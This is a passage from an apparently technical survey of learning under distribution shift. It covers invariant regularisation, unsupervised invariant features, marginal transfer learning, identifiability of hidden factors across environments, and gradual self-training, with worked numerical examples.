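After centring, every patient has the same mean, so MIR's penalty is zero. Variance-based invariant regularisation, or VIR, uses differences in the covariance matrices instead. If G_e is the covariance matrix of the inputs in environment e and Ḡ is the average over environments, VIR replaces H in the closed form with

H = average over environments of (G_e − Ḡ)².

If the covariance matrices differ only in the variance of the inputs along a fixed set of perpendicular directions, VIR penalises each direction according to how much its variance changes between environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee as for MIR, with this H in place of the covariance of the means.

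A simpler penalty on changes in the variance of the prediction would miss some unstable directions. In the paper's example, two uncorrelated features have variances 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in another. These changes cancel in the sum of the features, which has variance 3 in both environments, so the simpler penalty is zero. But in a test environment with variances 3 and 1, the sum has variance 4. VIR prevents the cancellation by squaring the matrix of changes before applying the weights, which gives the sum a penalty of 0.5.

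The stroke-volume experiment used recordings from 128 surgical patients, averaging 362 time steps each. A fixed network, trained earlier on simulated blood flow, turned each eight-second stretch of waveform into 140 numbers, and the methods fitted a linear predictor to these numbers. Each patient served in turn as the test case. Between 20 and 127 of the other patients had labels, and VIR used unlabelled waveforms from all 127.

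VIR had a lower average error than pooled ridge regression and group DRO at every number of labelled patients, with the largest improvement when few had labels. With labels for all training patients, VIR also did better among the patients with the largest errors. A method could achieve this by predicting almost no change for anyone, but VIR's predictions followed the changes within each patient about as well as pooling's did, with a median rank correlation of about 0.8 for both.

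The gap between ordinary VIR and its oracle was significant here, and Saengkyongam and colleagues describe the choice of γ as an open problem. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because no rule that must pick γ in advance could match the oracle exactly. The oracle chooses γ for each test patient after comparing predictions with that patient's labels, so it can regularise heavily for one patient and lightly for the next.

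Centring also leaves a version of the offset problem in the variances. In the worked example, raising the variance of y from 1 to 4 adds 3 to the variance of both features and to their covariance, as would a shared source of sensor noise with variance 3. Real patients differ in how much their stroke volume varies, which is why the experimenters divided each patient's error by the variance of that patient's outcome. VIR may therefore penalise some signal. Its good results suggest that other differences between patients matter more in these data, but the unlabelled waveforms alone could not have shown that.

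### Looking for invariance with no labels at all

MIR and VIR use labels to decide which of the steady directions predict y. Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, remove the labels entirely. Instead of a stable relation to the label, as in labelled IRM, their version looks for features φ(x) whose own distribution is stable:

P^i(φ(x)) = P^j(φ(x)) for all training environments i and j.

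A constant would satisfy this, so the method also fits a probabilistic model of the inputs and favours features that help to explain them.

Their linear method is principal invariant component analysis, or PICA. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most. PICA finds the direction of greatest variance among those that behave the same in two environments. It assumes bell-curve data and proceeds as follows:

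1. Subtract each environment's mean from its data.
2. Compute the two covariance matrices, Σ₁ and Σ₂.
3. Find every direction u for which (Σ₁ − Σ₂)u = 0.
4. Among these, choose the one with the largest total variance.

Norman and Meir test PICA on three-dimensional data with a stable signal along (1, 1, 1) and an environmental signal along (1, 1, −1). The stable signal has variance 1 in both environments, while the environmental signal has variance 10 in one and 2 in the other. Ordinary principal component analysis would mostly follow the environmental signal because it is stronger. PICA is restricted to directions perpendicular to (1, 1, −1), and of these, (1, 1, 2) captures the most stable signal. After centring, the data projected onto this direction have the same distribution in both environments.

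Norman and Meir present step 3 as equivalent to requiring equal variance along u. This holds in their model, where the environment scales all its signals up or down together, but not in general. In the cancellation example for VIR, the sum of the two features has equal variance but fails step 3, so PICA is stricter than its stated goal in such cases.

The other method is the variational invariant autoencoder, or VIAE. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. VIAE splits the code into an invariant part and an environmental part. All training environments share the encoder that produces the invariant part, but each has its own encoder for the environmental part. A shared decoder reconstructs the input from both parts. Training pushes the invariant codes towards the same bell curve in every environment, and the environmental codes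 towards a different centre for each environment.

Norman and Meir tested VIAE on two modified sets of handwritten digits. In the first set, a white square appears in the top-left corner in one environment and in the bottom-right in the other. In the second, the digits are red in one environment and green in the other. After ten unsupervised training runs, they used labels to fit linear classifiers to each part of the code. The table gives average accuracy on new images from the training environments.

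| What the classifier predicts | From which part of the code | Digits with squares | Coloured digits | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Invariant | 84.5% | 83.2% | 10% |
| Digit | Environmental | 36.2% | 34.5% | 10% |
| Environment | Invariant | 55.6% | 58.3% | 50% |
| Environment | Environmental | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The split works fairly well, though the environmental part retains some information about the digit. The invariant part may also contain environmental information that a linear classifier misses but a more flexible one could find. Norman and Meir do not compare these accuracies with those of an ordinary autoencoder, so it is unclear whether the split helps or hurts digit recognition.

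They also tried to redraw images from unseen environments in the style of a training environment. An unseen environment has no encoder of its own, so they averaged the outputs of the training environments' encoders. This worked reasonably well for squares in new corners but failed for blue digits. The blue channel was zero in every training image, so the training environments contained no variation in that direction. On photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the two environments, VIAE could change features associated with gender while roughly preserving expression and pose. The evidence for the celebrity result consists of example images, with no measure of how well the invariant part predicts anything.

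### Whether invariant features are useful

Features whose distribution stays the same across environments are not always the ones that predict the label. They are in Norman and Meir's digit sets, because each environment contains the same mixture of digits and only the decoration differs, but there are three other cases in which they are not.

A feature can have a stable distribution and contain no information about the label. Suppose a breast scan records room temperature, which varies widely but has the same distribution at every hospital. PICA would favour temperature over a fainter sign of malignancy. MIR would give temperature no weight, because it does not help predict the label in the labelled data.

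The distribution of a useful feature can also change. Malignancy was more common in the Duke test set than at Emory, so a feature that perfectly separated malignant from benign masses would have a different distribution at each. The constraint would exclude this feature for the same reason that exact alignment caused errors under label shift.

In the remaining case, a feature's distribution stays the same while its relation to the label changes. In Arjovsky's coloured digits, red is equally common in both training environments, so colour alone satisfies the constraint even though it predicts the label less reliably in one of them. Shape alone satisfies it too. Only a representation that includes both violates the constraint, because colour and shape agree more often in one environment than in the other. The constraint therefore gives no reason to prefer shape to colour.

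An equal distribution across environments is good evidence of a feature's usefulness only if the environments change the inputs but not the label frequencies or how features relate to the label. Recovering the hidden factors themselves would achieve more, but someone would still need to decide which factor matters for the task.

### Treating an unlabelled sample as an input

Instead of removing what varies, an algorithm can learn how its predictions should depend on it. Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed this in 2011 under the name marginal transfer learning ("marginal" refers to P(x), the marginal distribution of the inputs). The predictor takes both the case to classify and the unlabelled sample that it came from:

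prediction = f(P̂, x),

where P̂ is the observed distribution of inputs in that environment. Training uses labelled data from several environments. As *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) sets out, each example (x, y) becomes ((P̂, x), y), and ordinary supervised learning can then proceed.

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, motivate the idea with flow cytometry, which measures properties of individual cells in a blood sample. A pathologist often has to isolate one type of cell, such as lymphocytes, by drawing boundaries on scatter plots of these measurements. The right boundaries differ from patient to patient, but the pathologist can find them by looking at the patient's unlabelled plots. An algorithm could use a laboratory's archive of many expert-labelled plots to learn how the boundaries depend on the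 distribution of cells.

The method measures the similarity between examples with a kernel, a function that is large when two things are alike. It multiplies a kernel that compares two examples by a kernel that compares the samples from their environments, so a training example has most influence when both it and its environment resemble the new ones. If the second kernel always equals 1, the method ignores the environment and is the same as pooling. Blanchard and colleagues report better results than pooling on synthetic data and in three real applications.

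The method can succeed completely if P(x) determines P(y | x), meaning that two environments with the same input distribution always have the same labelling rule. The best f(P, x) is then as accurate in each environment as a predictor built with full knowledge of that environment. With more environments and larger samples, the algorithm approaches the best possible f even when this condition fails, but that f may be less accurate than the fully informed predictor. The result assumes that training and target environments come from the same population.

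The first worked example shows what this can gain over MIR. If all three environments have labels, an algorithm can learn the rule

0.5 × (x₁ − the environment's mean of x₁) + 0.25 × x₂.

Its error is 0.25 everywhere, even when x₁ shifts by 6, compared with about 0.49 for MIR. But MIR needed labels from only one environment and no data from the target. An algorithm with a flexible kernel might also fail to extend the rule to a shift of 6, since its training data would include shifts only up to 3.

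In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) instead learn a feature subspace that all the environments share, and prove their guarantees using Blanchard and colleagues' methods. Blanchard and colleagues mention a successful combination of the two approaches.

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) gives two necessary conditions for the extra sample to help. The sample must reveal something about the environment that the single input does not, and knowing the environment must improve the prediction once the input is known. Covariate shift fails the second condition by definition. Both conditions can be tested on labelled training environments by comparing classifiers with and without the extra information.

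On PACS, one image was enough to identify the environment almost perfectly, so a batch of images added nothing. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of everyday objects in several styles, a batch helped identify the environment, but even the true environment label did not improve object recognition. As expected from the conditions, marginal transfer learning did not help on either dataset.

A batch can still show that the environment is new. Müller and colleagues trained a model on every season except winter to predict bicycle rentals from the weather. Its squared error rose from 2.09 in the familiar seasons to 5.7 in winter, only slightly below an ordinary model's 6.08. But the model's summary of a batch distinguished winter from the other seasons perfectly, so a user could have known not to trust the forecasts.

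On the coloured digits, Müller and colleagues used such summaries to switch between a model that relied on colour and one that relied on shape. This gave 84.1% accuracy in the training environments and 73.1% in the test environment. Switching based on single images instead gave 84.0% and 14.0%, probably because an unusual rate of agreement between shape and colour is visible in a batch but not in one image. The method also needs a shape-based model, which they assumed was available.

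Labels from several environments also let marginal transfer learning handle the offset problem, provided that the features rise for the same reason in all of them. The algorithm learns to follow the features if they rise only when y rises, and to subtract their means if they rise only because of the sensors. But suppose that half of the environments where both means are 6 have a sensor offset and half have a true rise in y. Then P(x) no longer determines P(y | x). The best single rule raises its predictions by 3 on average, which is 3 too high where the sensors are offset and 3 too low where y has risen. Its error is 9.25 in both kinds of environment, and more unlabelled data cannot reduce it.

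## Recovering the hidden factors that change

Changing one scanner setting can alter every pixel of a scan. Penalising the directions in which pixel values change can suppress this effect, but it does not recover the setting. An algorithm that recovered the setting could describe the whole shift with one number. Latent factors are the hidden quantities that generate the data, such as a scanner setting or the size of a tumour.

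### Few mechanisms change at once

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Many pixels change, but in a list of the objects' positions, only the entries for the finger and the cube change. Changing the camera angle can alter every pixel.

Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis generalises the example. A mechanism is the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes, and the product of all the mechanisms is the joint distribution:

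P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁ | causes of s₁) × … × P(sₙ | causes of sₙ).

The hypothesis is that small changes in distribution usually alter only a few of these mechanisms. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, so P(altitude) differs between the two countries. But altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both, so P(temperature | altitude) hardly changes.

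Other ways of factorising the same distribution lack this property. In the first hospital example under label shift, malignancy affects the shape of a mass, so the causal factorisation is P(y)P(x | y). When the malignant share rose, only P(y) changed. In the reverse factorisation, P(x)P(y | x), the same shift changed both P(x), the share of irregular masses, and P(y | x), the chance of malignancy for each shape.

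If the hypothesis holds, a model built from the causal mechanisms needs little revision after a shift. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) also uses the hypothesis to learn which variables cause which. Its method selects the causal graph in which the fewest mechanisms change between environments, and provably finds the whole graph with high probability when shifts are sparse. The hypothesis gives little guidance when many mechanisms change at once, as may happen when a new hospital has different patients, scanners and referral rules.

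### An experiment on speed of adaptation

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a causal model adapts faster. They used two variables, A and B, each with ten possible values, and made A the cause of B. One model learned P(A) and P(B | A), and the other learned P(B) and P(A | B). Both can fit the training distribution equally well, so data from that distribution alone cannot show which is causal.

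The experimenters then changed P(A) and left P(B | A) alone. Ten probabilities that sum to 1 have 9 free parameters, so 9 parameters had to change in the causal model. In the reverse model, 9 had to change for P(B) and 9 for each of the ten distributions in P(A | B), a total of 99.

The test was run 10,000 times, with 100 changes to each of 100 training distributions. The causal model typically adapted faster, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples. With more examples, the two models became equally accurate.

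This gap can reveal an unknown causal direction. Bengio and colleagues gave each direction a starting probability of 50%, let both models adapt to a short sample from a changed distribution, and raised the probability of the direction whose model predicted the sample better while adapting. The probability of the correct direction approached 100% within 500 such episodes, even though the algorithm was given no information about the change except that it had happened.

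Counting parameters does not fully explain the result. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out that the usual error bounds for gradient descent depend mainly on how far the parameters have to move. They prove that when the cause changes, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal one, where K is the number of possible values.

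If the effect changes instead, the reverse model can adapt faster. In their version of this case, B takes a new distribution that no longer depends on A. With ten values, the causal model must revise 90 parameters and the reverse model all 99, but the reverse model's parameters may need smaller changes. In simulations with 20 values and mechanisms drawn as in the original experiment, the reverse model adapted faster after such changes. The causal model still adapted faster on average over an equal mix of changes to the cause and to the effect. Fast adaptation is therefore good evidence of causal direction only if there is reason to think that causes change at least as often as effects.

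The practical gains also look modest. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models, although their updates were concentrated in the modules that had changed. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) skips the adaptation step to save time and infers the causal direction from how well each model generalises to the changed distribution.

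All of these comparisons require A and B to be observed. If B is a diagnosis, observing it requires labels, and if the data are images, nobody has measured the factors. Bengio and colleagues tried a very small version of this harder problem, giving the algorithm A and B only after rotating them by an unknown angle. The algorithm learned to undo the rotation by searching for an angle that made adaptation fast. It had only one number to learn, whereas a network that extracts factors from images may have millions of parameters.

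### Why one distribution is not enough

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent factors, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution. The second pair could generate any data that the first pair could, so the factors are not identifiable, meaning that no sample, however large, can show which pair generated it.

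If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that do not follow bell curves, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the factors from a single distribution, except for their order, sign and scale (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

Hidden factors are harder to recover from nonlinear mixtures. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) describes a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, which shows that independence alone can't identify the factors when the data are independent draws from one distribution, whatever its shape. This is because any two measurements can be turned into an independent pair in more than one way. For example, suppose we replace the brightness of a mass with its percentile among masses of the same size.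 The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every size, so it is independent of size, and the two could be the hidden factors. But the factors could equally be brightness and the percentile of size among equally bright masses, which are also independent.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any set of two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many other sets would generate exactly the same data, and each factor in those sets depends on every original factor. This is the two-worlds argument applied to factors instead of labels.

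They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets, with six settings and 50 random starts for each combination. The settings and the random start seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models did separate the factors well, but identifying those models seemed to require labels for the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem covers arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that favours the right answer. Someone still has to supply an assumption that exploits this structure.

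### What a second environment adds

Changes in distribution can supply the missing information, and the linear case is small enough to solve by hand. Let two measurements depend on two independent factors:

x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂.

In matrix form this is x = As, with A = [1, 1; 0, 1]. The algorithm knows neither A nor the factors. Both factors have variance 1 in the first environment, and in the second the variance of s₂ rises to 4. The covariance matrices of the measurements are then

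Σ₁ = [2, 1; 1, 1] and Σ₂ = [5, 4; 4, 4].

The first matrix alone does not determine A. For example, the mixing matrix B = [1.4, −0.2; 0.8, 0.6] also produces Σ₁ from two factors of variance 1, since 1.4² + 0.2² = 2, 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. But B cannot produce Σ₂ with any choice of factor variances.

To find A, multiply the second covariance matrix by the inverse of the first:

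Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = [5, 4; 4, 4] [1, −1; −1, 2] = [1, 3; 0, 4].

The eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors it stretches without turning, are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the columns of A. The matrix stretches them by 1 and 4, the ratios by which the variances of s₁ and s₂ changed, so only s₂ changed. The algorithm can now compute s₁ = x₁ − x₂ and s₂ = x₂ for every case, but it cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the factors.

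The method works for any number of factors because Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = ADA⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix of variance ratios. Two environments are enough if all the ratios differ. If both variances had risen to 4, the product would be 4 times the identity matrix, every vector would be an eigenvector, and the second environment would not help separate the factors. With three factors and ratios of 1, 1 and 4, the algorithm could isolate the factor that changed but could not separate the other two. A very sparse shift therefore reveals little about the factors that stay the same, and separating them requires more environments in which they change.

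### Nonlinear mixing

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, extend this idea to any smooth, invertible mixing function. Their method uses a time series in which the factors' distributions change slowly:

1. Divide the series into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label each data point with the number of its segment.
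3. Train a neural network to predict the segment from the data point.
4. Apply linear ICA to the features in the network's last hidden layer.

The labels in step 2 cost nothing, since they come from the time at which each point was recorded. A single factor shows why predicting them helps. Let s follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in one segment and variance 4 in another of the same length. The logarithm of the odds that a point came from the second segment is

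0.375s² − 0.69.

The network receives only the measurement x, not s. If x = s³, it has to learn |x|^(2/3), which equals s². A different mixing function would require a different formula in x, but the result would still be s². The mixing function stretches the data the same way in both segments, so its effect on the two probability densities cancels out of the odds.

With n factors, the log odds are a weighted sum of the factors' squares, with different weights for each segment. If the variances change independently enough, the features contain all n squares in a linear mixture, and linear ICA can separate them because squares are not normally distributed. This takes at least n + 1 segments, one as a reference and n to compare with it. Hyvärinen and Morioka also prove that the signs lost by squaring can in principle be recovered. In their simulations with 20 factors, predicting the segment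 became harder as the mixing function became more nonlinear, so a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and perfect training may not hold in practice.

The 2018 paper by Hyvärinen and colleagues allows the index to be time or any other observed variable u that affects the factors' distributions, such as a hospital number, as long as the factors are independent of one another given u. A network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. The theorem requires at least 2n + 1 values of u when the factor distributions change in sufficiently complex ways.

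In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) build the same idea into a variational autoencoder, which also learns a probability distribution over its codes. An ordinary variational autoencoder assumes one distribution of codes for all the data, and they prove that this leaves the factors unidentifiable. In the identifiable version, each factor's distribution depends on u, while the decoder stays the same. If u changes k numbers in each distribution (k = 2 for a mean and a variance), there are nk functions to separate, so by the earlier counting argument the method needs nk + 1 environments.

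The fixed decoder is a strong assumption. If one hospital's scanner blurs images and another's does not, the same factors produce different scans, and the theorem no longer applies. One can treat blur as another factor, but that increases n and the number of hospitals needed.

### Interventions on hidden causes

Real factors often influence one another or share a cause. Breast density and cancer risk, for example, both depend on age. Causal representation learning tries to recover such factors and the causal links between them from raw data. Environments with interventions on a few of the factors are especially useful for this.

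Gene experiments provide many such environments, because biologists can switch off chosen genes and measure the cells. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) assume that the latent factors are normally distributed and that each intervention adds a fixed amount to them. To identify a space of n factors, they need a reference condition and at least n others whose shifts are linearly independent. Even then, a rotation of the factors remains undetermined, because only the means change between conditions.

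Assuming that few factors shift between environments can remove the rotation ambiguity. Suppose the two factors have variance 1 everywhere, and their means are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2) in three environments. The interventions that produce the second and third environments each shift one factor. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the means in those environments become (2.12, 2.12) and (−1.41, 1.41), so each intervention shifts both factors. The two descriptions fit the data equally well, but an algorithm that favours sparse shifts will choose the unrotated one.

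*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies this preference to gene experiments. Its autoencoder learns which factors each intervention changes, without using labels for the targets. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) gives conditions under which an algorithm can recover factors because an observed variable affects few of them, or because each factor depends on few others from earlier times.

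Preferring sparse shifts gives the wrong factors if the real shifts are not sparse. If the true means in the last two environments were (3, 3) and (−2, 2), a rotation by 45 degrees would turn them into (4.24, 0) and (0, 2.83). The algorithm would choose this sparser description and return two mixtures of the true factors. The mistake could not be detected from the unlabelled data.

| Approach | What must change between environments | Environments for n factors | For 10 factors | What remains unknown |
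|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two covariance matrices, linear mixing | Variances, by a different ratio for each factor | 2 | 2 | Order, sign and scale |
| Time-contrastive learning | One number per factor, such as its variance | n + 1 | 11 | Order, and a separate transformation of each factor |
| Contrastive learning with a general index | Distributions, in sufficiently complex ways | 2n + 1 | 21 | Order, and a separate transformation of each factor |
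| Identifiable variational autoencoder | k numbers per factor | nk + 1 | 21 if k = 2 | Usually the same, but also a linear mixture if only means change |
| Additive shifts in latent space | Means, in n independent directions | n + 1 | 11 | A rotation, unless the shifts are sparse |

These are minimum numbers. Forty hospitals with nearly identical scanners and patients could still fail to provide enough variation.

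### Where the environment index comes from

Every method in the table requires a record of which environment each data point came from. Hospitals usually keep this record, but images collected from the internet may not have one. An algorithm could then try to divide the data into environments itself.

Even with labels, pooled data may not reveal how the environments were originally divided, as the coloured digits show. When the two training environments are pooled, shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%. In the true division into halves, colour is right 90% of the time in one half and 80% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. The same pooled set could also be divided so that shape is right 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, with colour right 85% of the time in both. In either case, shape and colour are both right for 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the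 pooled images, and the other combinations match too. But the second division would make colour the stable feature instead of shape.

In their 2022 work on a method called ZIN, Lin and colleagues reported that environments cannot in general be inferred from pooled data without auxiliary information. For the digits, the date of each image might be enough. If colour became less reliable from one month to the next while shape did not, the first division would match the dates.

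The index must also correspond to real changes. Suppose someone pools equal amounts of data from the two environments in the linear example and splits the pooled data at random. Both halves have the covariance matrix [3.5, 2.5; 2.5, 2.5], so Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ is the identity matrix and comparing the halves reveals nothing about the hidden factors. Time segments have the same problem if the distribution is the same in each.

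### Whether recovered factors improve prediction

In the linear example, suppose that y = s₁ + noise with variance 1, and that only the first environment has labels. With enough labels, least squares on the raw measurements gives the rule y = x₁ − x₂, which remains correct in the second environment, so recovering the factors adds nothing here. More generally, if the mixing is invertible and the label depends on the factors in the same way in every environment, the shift is a covariate shift.

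The benefit appears when labels are scarce. Under the formula from Ge and colleagues, the excess squared error in the second environment with n labels is about the trace of Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ divided by n, or (1 + 4)/n = 5/n. A learner that knew that only s₁ mattered would estimate one weight, with an excess error of about 1/n, so it would need a fifth as many labels for the same error. If y depended only on s₂ instead, knowing that would reduce the error only from 5/n to 4/n. The learner can discover from unlabelled data that s₁ is steady, but it needs labels or outside knowledge to tell which factor predicts y.

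The gain could be larger if the label is itself one of the factors, as when a tumour helps to determine what a scan shows. Recovering the factors would then recover the label up to a transformation, and a few diagnosed scans could be enough to identify which factor is the label and which direction along it indicates a tumour. This requires scans that contain enough information to determine every factor, and noisy scans may not.

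Experiments have yet to show a clear advantage. Locatello and colleagues found no sign that models with better-separated factors needed fewer labels for later tasks, though their models had no environment index. In the 2025 gene study, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that their method predicted the effects of new combinations of interventions better than earlier deep-learning methods, but only about as well as a linear version of itself, even though it worked well in simulations that satisfied its assumptions. Predicting cell measurements under known interventions is also an easier task to set up than predicting a diagnosis at a hospital where nobody knows what has changed.

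## Learning how a distribution moves over time

Data from forty months at one hospital have a natural order, unlike data from forty hospitals. An algorithm can track the change from month to month by updating the model on each unlabelled batch as it arrives, which only requires each change to be small. It can also try to extrapolate, or predict a distribution from which it has no data yet, but this requires the changes to follow a pattern.

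### Tracking with pseudo-labels

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse a simple tracking method called gradual self-training:

1. Train a classifier on labelled source data.
2. Use it to pseudo-label the next unlabelled batch.
3. Train a new classifier on those pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later batch.

Suppose a scanner gives one reading per mass. At the source, benign masses read −2 and malignant ones read 2, both are equally common, and the boundary is at 0. As the scanner ages, every reading rises by 1 each month. After one month the readings are −1 and 3. The boundary at 0 still separates them, so every pseudo-label is correct, and refitting moves the boundary to the new midpoint, 1. A month later the readings are 0 and 4, the boundary at 1 labels them correctly, and refitting moves it to 2. After four months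 the readings are 2 and 6 and the boundary is at 4, with no errors along the way. The original boundary at 0 would now label every mass malignant, misclassifying the benign half.

The method works here for any monthly step below 2, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest masses. If the scanner added 2.5 a month, the first batch would have readings of 0.5 and 4.5. The boundary at 0 would label both malignant, and the next classifier would have no benign examples to learn from.

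The last batch alone could not replace the sequence, because its readings of 2 and 6 fit more than one history. In the true history, both classes moved by 4. In another, malignant masses stayed at 2 and benign ones moved from −2 to 6, which would reverse every label. The average reading moves by 4 in both histories, so it cannot distinguish them. With monthly batches, the reversed labelling would require the classes to swap places within some month, with one jumping by 5 and the other by 3. The unlabelled batches do not rule out such a swap, but assuming that no class moves by 2 or more in a month does.

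The path matters even more when the classes rotate. Suppose each mass has two readings, with benign masses at (−2, 0) and malignant ones at (2, 0), and both positions turn around the origin by 30 degrees a month. After six months the classes have swapped places, which reverses the label at each position but leaves P(x) the same as at the source. Comparing only the first and last batches would therefore reveal no shift. Gradual self-training turns its boundary by 30 degrees each month and ends with the right labels.

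### How well tracking works

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. The first was synthetic, with two bell-curve classes in 100 dimensions. The second used handwritten digits rotated by gradually increasing angles, from 0–5 degrees in the source to 55–60 degrees in the target. The third, Portraits, consists of photographs of American high-school seniors, to be classified by gender. Its source photographs date from 1905 to 1935 and its target photographs from 1969 to 1973.

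| Method | Synthetic | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, unchanged | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled batches pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The two bottom rows use the same unlabelled data, so the gap between them comes from using the batches in order. The gap is nearly 50 points for the digits but only about 5 for the photographs, which were naturally ordered and where nobody controlled how much the data changed between batches.

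Gradual self-training may not help when the distribution shifts gradually but each example changes abruptly. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures in which a growing share of the digits had turned by 55 to 60 degrees, so each digit still made the whole turn at once. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as self-training directly on the target.

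Gradual self-training can also fail if training does not move the boundary. In the scanner example, the boundary at 0 already fits the first month's pseudo-labels perfectly, so a training method that only counts errors could leave it there. By the third month, the classifier would then label every mass malignant. Regularisation, such as a limit on the size of the weights, solves this by favouring a boundary far from the data. On the rotated digits, gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy with regularisation and 45.8% without it. More data did not close the gap. In an experiment that rotated one fixed set of images in small steps, accuracy was 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without it for 2,000 images, and 87.4% and 55.1% for 20,000.

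Pseudo-labels must also be definite. A classifier that trains on its own probabilities, such as "70% malignant", already matches them, so the training does not change it. Accuracy on the rotated digits was 44.1% when probabilities replaced definite labels.

### How errors accumulate

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss after T steps is at most

β^(T+1) × (α₀ + a term that shrinks like 1/√n), where β = 2/(1 − ρR).

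Here α₀ is the classifier's loss on the source and n is the size of each unlabelled batch. The loss counts confident mistakes fully and penalises correct predictions that are too close to the boundary. ρ is the furthest that any input has to move to turn one month's distribution for a class into the next month's. The target margin in training is 1/R, and the proof requires ρ to be smaller than this. It also assumes that label frequencies stay the same and that some linear classifier separates the classes well at every step.

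In the scanner example the margin is 2 and ρ is 1, so ρR = 0.5 and β = 4. With unlimited data and no initial loss, the bound is zero at every step. If the initial loss is 1%, the bound is 16% after one step, 64% after two and above 100% after three. Even with tiny steps β is at least 2, so the bound at least doubles with each step. This growth is partly real. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence in which the loss itself grows exponentially despite unlimited unlabelled data.

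More structure in the data can prevent this growth. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, the class means move slowly compared with their separation, and unlabelled data are unlimited, a version of the method that limits how much the classifier can change at each step recovers the best classifier every time.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps:

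target error ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)).

O and Õ omit constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic ones. The source error is ε₀, and Δ is the average distance between consecutive distributions, so TΔ is the total path length. The term T/√n accounts for the errors that each round of pseudo-labelling adds. The last term shrinks as T grows because more steps supply more data. In experiments on four datasets (two of altered digits, Portraits, and a table of forest measurements), the target error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

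The linear bound can be looser than the exponential bound. It increases with the distance travelled even if the classes remain perfectly separated, so for the scanner it grows each month while the exponential bound stays at zero. The distance is also between joint distributions of inputs and labels, so it cannot be measured from unlabelled batches. In the rotation example, the input distribution after six months is identical to the source's, but the joint distribution is very different.

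If the intermediate batches are missing, an algorithm can try to generate them. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes GOAT, which generates data along the shortest path between two input distributions in a feature space and then applies gradual self-training. The paper reports large improvements when few real intermediate batches are available. In the scanner example, the path that minimises squared distance moves both classes right by 4, so the generated batches would match the missing months. In the rotation example, the two input distributions are identical, so the shortest path involves no movement, and self-training on the generated batches would reinforce the wrong labels. GOAT therefore relies on an assumption about how the distribution moved, because it lacks the evidence that real intermediate batches would have provided.

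### Predicting the next distribution

Tracking needs data from every month up to the present. Lampert (2014), in *Predicting the Future Behavior of a Time-Varying Probability Distribution*, predicts the distribution one step ahead:

1. Summarise each month's sample by a list of averages, called its kernel mean embedding. With a suitable kernel the list is infinitely long and determines the distribution completely, but the algorithm only has to compute similarities between samples.
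2. Learn a linear rule A that turns each month's summary μ_t into the next, so that μ_(t+1) ≈ Aμ_t.
3. Apply A to the latest summary.
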